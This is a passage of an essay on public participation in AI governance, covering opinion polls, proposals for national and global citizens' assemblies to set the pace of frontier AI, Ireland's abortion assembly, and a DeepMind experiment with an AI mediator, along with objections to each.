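The questions are paraphrased. With 2,000 respondents, sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the wording of the questions matters more. The institute's 64 per cent combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never build superhuman AI. The institute also campaigns for a ban. Gallup's question doesn't distinguish people who would accept a month's delay from people who would accept twenty years.

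Polls from 2026 suggest that nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent, but that there is little consensus on whom to trust with it (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*). One survey Rose cites found that people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry. In an NBC exit poll from the midterms, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those voters could have had very different concerns, from electricity bills to superintelligence.

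Polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. They can show that a policy lacks support, which is useful when a company or politician claims to speak for the public. But most respondents answer within seconds, and they don't have to hear the other side or agree on a rule others could accept.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

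Unlike poll respondents, the members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. They are chosen by lot, and the aim, according to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Frequently asked questions*, is to form a small-scale version of the population, with everyone in that population having a roughly equal chance of selection.

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global one in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). They describe the AI race as a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will settle for a hare. For companies and countries, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

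A shared slowdown requires a high level of trust, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of five parties values a slowdown by all five at 4 and racing at 3, and gets nothing if it holds back while another races. Each should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that all four others will. If each of the others is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently, the chance that all four do is only 66 per cent, so everyone races. If each is 95 per cent likely, the chance rises to 81 per cent and the slowdown can hold.

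Landemore and Tang therefore think the parties need assurance more than coercion. Outside evaluators could report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies hire those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments, so every side might believe what it reports. It would be sensible for evaluators to establish what a system can do and for the assembly to judge how much risk is acceptable.

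A 2021 global assembly on climate change shows how selection by lot could work without a world register of voters. The organisers drew 100 places by lot, giving more populated areas a greater chance. Local organisations recruited several candidates in each place, and a second lottery picked the members. But 100 members are too few to represent countries reliably. Germany has about 1 per cent of the world's people, so a purely random group of 100 would include no Germans about 37 per cent of the time. With 1,000 members, that would almost never happen. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes plans for a new global assembly, which would also begin with climate.

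The assembly's independence is harder to arrange. Organisers could hardly recruit and protect members in China without the state's permission, and members who criticised Chinese policy might be in danger when they went home. Without Chinese members, the Chinese government would have little reason to trust the assembly. This is a serious weakness because the plan is meant to reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other.

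Landemore had set out a broader plan a few weeks earlier, on what AI should be for as well as how to govern it. AI models would first consult people online and produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People would then debate the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the draft. She would use the big AI companies' chatbots for the first stage because only they can reach so many people quickly. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

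No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades although many governments violate it. Those who refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies. That threat might influence a small country, but it is much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

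A national assembly's decisions could carry financial consequences, as the biologists' rules did. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. They would choose from drafts by AI laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. To win certain federal contracts, companies would have to train a model on one of the three. The plan doesn't limit how fast companies develop models, but a willing government could add such a limit to its contracts.

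### Ireland's assembly and a machine mediator

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly shows how long it can take to get from a first meeting to a new law. Its 99 members first met on 15 October 2016, and one of their subjects was the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In April 2017, 64 per cent of members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66 per cent to 34. The president signed the new abortion law on 20 December 2018, 26 months after the first meeting.

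Members finished their work on abortion in about six of the 26 months. Politicians, the referendum and the drafting of the law took up the other twenty. Even if AI's time horizon doubled only every seven months, which is METR's older and slower estimate, it would grow about 13-fold in 26 months.

AI might shorten the discussions. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Their experiments included 5,734 people in Britain, most of whom considered public policy questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements that the group might support. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule was used to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen draft, and the system revised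 it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups ended less divided than they began. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, which made the comparison easier for the AI. Group members never spoke to each other, and they may have accepted a well-written statement without changing their minds about anything important. The experiment supports using AI to draft and summarise, but it is weaker evidence that AI can replace discussion.

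### Objections to giving the public a larger part

Deliberation is slow. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that slowing things down a little may be part of the purpose, but that helps only if companies wait for the result. Holding assemblies before a crisis is a better answer. Members could decide what evidence should trigger a pause and how far officials may go in an emergency. Officials could then respond in a day, within those limits.

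The controversy over recombinant DNA offers some evidence that randomly chosen citizens could understand AI well enough to help make decisions about it, though many people doubt this. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and had a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, study them. The board questioned scientists on both sides and, in January 1977, recommended letting the work proceed with safeguards beyond the federal rules. The council put such rules into law the next month. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the city appointed these residents instead of drawing lots, and they had to judge laboratory safety in one town, not the future of a global industry.

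Assembly members could also be easy to manipulate, because someone has to choose the experts, write the briefing papers and summarise the discussion. Using AI to write the summaries adds to that danger. Landemore cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any country in the survey. A summary by such a model could unintentionally move a global text towards the model's values. Using several models would help only if they didn't share the same bias. Organisers should publish the original contributions, let critics produce rival summaries, and have members vote on the final wording themselves.

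The most serious problem is that those in power can ignore a citizens' assembly. In France, 150 citizens met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three and his government weakened others. When members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

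Making an assembly's decisions binding would create a different problem. Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians* argues that randomly chosen citizens should replace elected politicians. The Nation's review, *Can We Save Democracy?*, objects that her proposals would take the democracy out of democracy. The criticism has force because people who weren't drawn would have no vote on who governed them and couldn't remove anyone at the next election.

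Ireland avoided both problems because its assembly could only make recommendations and every voter could take part in the final decision. But its parliament didn't have to hold the referendum. If a legislature wanted an assembly on AI to matter, it could pass a law before the assembly first met, requiring legislators to vote on its recommendations within, say, three months. Legislators could still reject the recommendations, but they would have to do so in public and explain themselves to voters.
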